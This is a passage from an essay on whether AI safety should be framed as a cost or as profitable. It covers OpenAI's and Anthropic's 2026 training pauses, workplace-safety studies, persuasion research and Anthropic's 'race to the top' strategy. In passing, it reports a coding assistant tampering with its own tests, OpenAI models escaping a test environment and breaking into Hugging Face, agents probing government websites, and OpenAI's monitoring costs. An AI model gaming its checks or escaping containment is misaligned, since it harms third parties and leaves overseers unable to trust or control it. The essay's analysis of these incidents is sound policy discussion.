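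He recommends giving the safety organisation its own budget, leaders outside the usual chain of command, and a part in everyday decisions such as what counts as an anomaly. At an AI company, a safety team with its own engineers and chips could help investigate why the coding assistant tampered with its tests, and perhaps shorten the delay from a week to three days. That would still be a cost, but the product manager would have less reason to resent the people who pointed it out.

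### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's rules.

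The Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Cost framing is most useful in this form, because OpenAI gave a specific number along with its decision to accept that cost, and engineers can now try to reduce it.

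The pause also resulted partly from an earlier promise. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. The company had never before paused any development over safety. Staff may have learned that OpenAI follows its rules even when that delays its work. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time. What staff learned may therefore depend on whether the promise survived.

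Outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI gave up. 刘 notes that investors were already disappointed with its growth, which would make a slowdown more painful and the sacrifice more convincing. But some people online suggested that a lab could use a safety pause to explain away a training run that was going badly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also short of computing power by September, when it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position loses less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

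OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes agents probing government websites in unexpected ways. Both pauses came soon after incidents, when Woods would expect safety staff to have the most influence, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do after a year without incidents.

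### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capability to alignment and related projects.

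The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how long a six-week delay to this one stage of Anthropic's work would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The postponement is shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

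Another of Anthropic's measures might do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to speed up its own capability research. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this wait as AI takes over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They measure only time, not what Anthropic achieves with the extra six weeks. If it makes its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have reduced risk more than one would expect from 2 or 3 days.

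Staff are unlikely to judge the delay by a forecast of when dangerous AI arrives. They will notice that a training run started late and that more than 100 colleagues have new jobs. The delay could therefore be a strong signal to them that safety comes first, even if it does little to reduce risk. That is slightly worrying, because a company could earn its employees' trust with sacrifices that achieve very little.

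It may not have been much of a sacrifice, either. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, but Anthropic's engineers know whether the run was ready in November. If it was, they have seen the company give up part of its lead without an accident forcing it to, which is more than OpenAI's staff saw. Otherwise, executives took credit for a sacrifice they didn't make, and the engineers know it, which would probably do more damage than saying nothing.

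### When the cost becomes a reason to stop paying

In February 2026, nine months before the delay, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It dropped an earlier commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. Competition was central to its explanation, but the company didn't cite lost revenue. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

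Amodei (2026) still takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

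The cost of slowing down was used in two ways in the same year. In November it showed that Anthropic was serious about the delay, and in February it helped justify withdrawing a promise. Once people can see the cost of a precaution, they can decide that it is too high. A fixed rule, such as the manager's refusal to release a coding assistant with an unexplained result, avoids that argument while it lasts. But the people who wrote the rule can change it, and competition gives them a reason to.

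Being open about the cost may help more when companies talk to governments and to each other. *Pacing the Frontier*, which had grown to 1,386 signatures, says that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow everyone down. People who believed that safety cost nothing would have no reason to ask for this. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman also raised the idea of a joint pause with rival labs.

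The companies prefer to call this "pacing", which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes as a more anodyne term, noting that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The word makes slowing down sound easier than it is. A company that delays alone for six weeks may lose its lead, but if its main rivals delay for the same six weeks, it keeps its place and gives up much less by taking the precaution.

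## Is it better to argue that safety pays?

A manager who doesn't want to call safety a cost can argue that it makes money. If it does, the researcher who wants another week of testing is on the same side as the sales team, and nobody has to defend the delay as a sacrifice.

AE Studio, which made the case for a negative alignment tax, took this argument to Washington in early 2025. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* addresses policymakers who associate safety with compliance costs and lost market share. Its main comparison is with the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed the designers' idea of a light, agile plane as impractical, but air forces around the world eventually bought it because it outperformed heavier ones, without having to share the designers' theories. AE Studio expects aligned AI to win customers in the same way. It has also compared alignment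 to clean energy, and expects early investment to bring the costs of aligned AI down. But an air force that buys a more agile plane gets the benefit itself, so the F-16 comparison applies only to safety faults that hurt the customer.

AE Studio lists ten research papers as evidence that alignment improves performance. Several describe methods for making models better at mathematics or planning, such as training them to criticise wrong solutions. If any method that makes answers more accurate counts as alignment, then alignment improves performance almost by definition. Another paper reports a way to keep most of the abilities that preference training erodes, which is a smaller loss rather than a gain. AE Studio concedes that not every technique will improve performance, but concludes that "on balance, alignment is not a cost".

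The company stands to benefit from that conclusion, because it researches neglected alignment methods and asks government and industry to support more of this work. One of its proposals would require computing centres on federal land to set aside some of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research. That condition would exclude precautions that make models less capable, which are the ones companies have the least reason to fund on their own.

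### Do safer companies do better?

Researchers have tested the business case more directly in ordinary workplaces, where they can count injuries and bankruptcies. California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, and *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this to compare 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency hadn't inspected.

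Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, as Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee in testimony with the same title. The researchers counted insurance claims instead of companies' own injury logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs, which can look like a rise in injuries. The inspections had no clear effect on business:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% margin of error |
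|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to 5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to 3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to 8.8% |

The sales figure is compatible with a serious loss or a sizable gain. Survival is also hard to judge from so few firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms (about 18) and 5.6% of the others (about 23) had gone out of business.

Levine called the study a randomised trial, but a U.S. Department of Labor review disagreed. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had randomly drawn firms, so they had to pick comparison firms by industry, region and size. The reviewers rated the evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

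A later study by the same team did use a proper lottery for inspections, covering 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded it, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, narrowly missing statistical significance. It had no significant effect on any business outcome. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers handled workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later anyway.

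These studies suggest that companies can become somewhat safer without obvious harm to the business. They don't show that companies would have made the improvements unprompted. It took an inspector with legal powers to bring them about, even though Levine estimates that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. (Most of that is indirect costs such as lost production, which he took from a survey of executives.)

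For *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon for 25 years. They measured safety by claims for disabling injuries, such as those that kept someone off work for at least three days. Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the research team had expected the opposite.

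The advantage was greatest among large, old companies. For those with more than 100 employees, it lasted until claims reached about $9 million a quarter, which hardly any company would reach. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims.

The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the result. For example, a busy company puts more people at risk and is also less likely to close. Pagell and colleagues adjusted for growth, staff turnover, output per worker and industry, though sometimes only with rough proxies. Their data also couldn't show why companies with claims lasted longer. Anthony Veltri, a co-author, says in Rosbach's *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that unsafe organisations "gain an economic advantage", which is plausible but goes further than the data.

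### Why both results can be true

The two studies mostly looked at different companies. Those in the California study had a single site and an average of 34 employees. Pagell and colleagues found little advantage in being unsafe among companies of roughly that size, so for small firms the two results nearly agree.

They also asked different questions. An inspection prompts a company to fix particular problems, some of which may be cheap. Going years without a serious injury may require much more expensive changes. The figures below are invented:

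| Change | Cost to the company | Injury costs the company avoids | Injury costs workers and others avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on the machines | $10,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| A slower production line | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

A company that fits the guards after an inspection has fewer injuries and is $15,000 better off. A company that also slows its line ends up $45,000 worse off than if it had done nothing, even though the slower line is worthwhile when everyone's savings are counted. A competitor that does neither could well outlast the company that does both.

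That fits Pagell's own explanation. In University College Dublin's *Study warns that companies providing safe workplaces are 20% more likely to* (2020), he says that some companies turn safety into a competitive advantage but are not typical, and that workers and society bear most of the costs of poor safety. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting Workplace Safety Right* calls the choice between safety and productivity a "false trade-off", partly because some plants did well at both. Those plants show that a company can avoid the trade-off, but most companies may still face it.

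AI developers probably take precautions of both kinds. Stopping a coding assistant from lying about its work is like fitting the guards. Spending months testing for a rare disaster is more like slowing the line, because most of the benefit would go to people who are not customers.

### Which argument persuades people?

A true argument can still fail to persuade a manager. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, studied employees who tried to get their companies to act on social issues such as poverty or the environment. They asked 141 working adults to recall such attempts. They also surveyed 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employee described the argument, and the manager rated how persuasive it was. In both surveys, moral language tied to the company's mission and values was more effective than moral language alone or economic language.

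The experiment found the opposite. *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* (University of Michigan, 2019) reports that 170 adults imagined they were supervisors at a manufacturing company where an employee suggested a green technology. They found the economic argument more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer thinks they may have answered as they believed managers should, by focusing on profit. That may be true, but this was the only one of the three studies in which the researchers controlled the wording. In the surveys, employees who appealed to the mission may have had more success because they worked for more sympathetic companies. I conclude only that the business case is not reliably the better argument, although many employees assume it is.

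The situation in this research is fairly similar to that of a researcher who asks a product manager for an extra week. AI labs often put safety in their mission statements, so the researcher can easily link the request to the mission. However, asking a company to pay for a green technology is a smaller request than asking it to hold back its main product.

The business case can also put off the people it is supposed to help. *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) compared two reasons companies give for wanting a diverse workforce: that it improves performance and that it is fair. More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use the performance argument, according to London Business School. In five experiments, each with between 151 and 1,019 participants, people read one of the arguments and said how much they expected to belong at the company. Gay, lesbian and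 transgender professionals, women in science and technology, and African American students expected to belong less after reading the performance argument than after reading the fairness argument, and this made them less interested in joining.

However, *Making the Case for Diversity*, a conference poster by Hu, Chang and Milkman (2022), reported no significant difference between the justifications it compared. People responded best when told that they were the best candidate.

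Diversity also differs greatly from AI safety. Georgeac and Rattan attribute the effect to people's fear that colleagues will judge them by stereotypes about their group, and that fear has no obvious counterpart in a decision about testing. The closest parallel is probably in hiring, where a safety researcher who hears that a lab values safety because customers do might reasonably wonder what will happen to the safety team if customers lose interest.

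### When safety stops paying

That researcher's worry is the main objection to the business case. A lab that tests its models because testing is profitable has no reason to keep testing when a competitor is about to release first and the test is for a fault that no customer would notice.

Companies do seem to cut corners on safety when profits are at stake. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* describes research by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, who found that managers under pressure to meet earnings expectations may risk workers' safety. They linked the extra injuries partly to heavier workloads. But this doesn't show that managers who had justified safety as profitable were quicker to abandon it than those who had justified it on other grounds.

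Kauff, Schmid and Christ (2020), in *When good for business is not good enough*, came closer to testing that, although again for diversity rather than safety. They predicted that people who value ethnic diversity because it helps groups succeed would turn against minorities when a diverse group did badly. In their first experiment, 109 Germans worked on an advertising task in what they believed was an online team. The researchers gave them invented results, so that some thought their mixed team had done worse than all-German ones. Three more experiments also compared the belief that diversity is useful with the belief that it is just. Across all four experiments, some of the evidence pointed in the predicted direction but the effect was not robust, so the objection is sensible but has only weak support from the best available test.

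Defenders of the argument that safety pays can reply that a company that does some safety work for profit is still safer than one that does none. Preference training spread through the industry because it made models easier to sell. Inspections in California reduced injuries regardless of what managers thought of their workers.

Whether the business case helps a lab may depend on who hears it. Suppose researchers propose ten precautions and four of them pay for themselves. A manager who cares only about profit would have adopted none, and now adopts four. Another manager, who thinks the lab has a duty to prevent harm, would have adopted eight. If this manager hears the business case and starts judging each precaution by whether it pays for itself, the number falls to four, and the lab loses as many precautions from this manager as it gains from the first. This is a realistic concern because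 arguing that safety pays prompts people to weigh costs and benefits, just as calling safety a cost does. In experiments by Rees and colleagues, thinking about costs and benefits removed the advantage of seeing a decision as an ethical one.

A lab could avoid much of this loss by using the business case only for the four precautions that pay, and making the others a condition of release. Williams's *The Social Psychology of Inclusion* provides weak evidence that rules work better than promises of profit. In one of her experiments, people choosing between job candidates were less likely to pick a Black candidate after reading about diversity's benefits to profit and performance than after reading about civil rights law, which applies whether or not obeying it is profitable.

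### Staying ahead in order to be safe

According to the business case, safety helps a company compete. Some people at AI labs also argue the reverse, that a company has to compete well to make AI safe. If careless developers will build powerful AI anyway, it seems better for a careful one to build it first.

Anthropic's stated reasons for working at the frontier are more qualified. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, its chief executive says that not building AI means giving up its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore set out to build carefully, succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says he asked new recruits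 to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's good practices had attracted them. After a few did so, he says, those companies took much more interest in those practices.

He also admits that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team there, thinks the company has handled this tension badly. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he writes that most people there are sincere about safety, and that their sincerity is part of the problem. People who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to do so. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic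 fall behind.

Zarkesh sees this in how the company's strategy changed. At first it wasn't sure it should do capability research. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually it came to see faster progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. The safety policies he lists as having given way to competition include Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it dropped in February, and its plan to end "zero data retention", which it reversed. Under that arrangement, Anthropic keeps no copy of what some business customers send to its models. Keeping copies would presumably have helped it detect misuse.

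Zarkesh also says that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because its argument for staying ahead depends on their being less trustworthy. A more charitable view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's own speed harder to justify. He says he didn't fully recognise his own motivated reasoning until he left.

His letter is one person's interpretation, and he gives Anthropic a good deal of credit, including for delaying its next model and moving researchers to safety work. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal (2026) in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. Competition might have produced the same policy changes without any belief about who deserves to lead, in which case the belief only made them easier to accept. David Karpf (2026) favours a simpler explanation in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He argues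 that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in the company.

The case for staying ahead has some merit. CA23 (2026), in a critique titled *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, accepts that commercial success helps a company influence policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But a lead makes AI safer only if the company eventually uses that time for safety, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to use.

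Gaining the lead can also use up more time than it provides. Suppose two labs are each two years from building a dangerous AI. The more careful lab speeds up and will now get there in 15 months. Its rival speeds up in response and will get there in 18. The careful lab has a three-month lead, which it can use to make its system safer. But the rival's first dangerous AI now arrives six months earlier, so everyone else has six months less to prepare for it.

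In an AI lab, this framing would give the manager of the coding assistant another argument against the extra week of testing. The manager could say that if the release is late, customers will go to a less careful company, so releasing on time is safer. That is harder for a researcher to answer than a complaint about lost sales. The researcher can answer that complaint by saying that safety is worth the money, but this doesn't help when the manager already agrees that safety comes first and uses it as the reason to skip the test.

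People who believe that safety and capability support each other can still favor slower development. Amodei argues in his September essay that researchers can learn far more about alignment from today's models than from those of 2023, which were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He concludes that now is the time to slow down, because researchers can finally use the extra time well.

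Zarkesh is concerned about what happens when slowing down requires an agreement. On 22 November OpenAI published figures that labs normally keep secret, showing how well its models predict text, as a possible basis for a shared limit on progress. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", though he recognises that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it. Any such limit will have real flaws and will hurt some labs more than others. He worries that a company convinced it has to lead will always be able to find a reasonable objection, and may not be able to tell whether it is objecting to protect safety or its lead.
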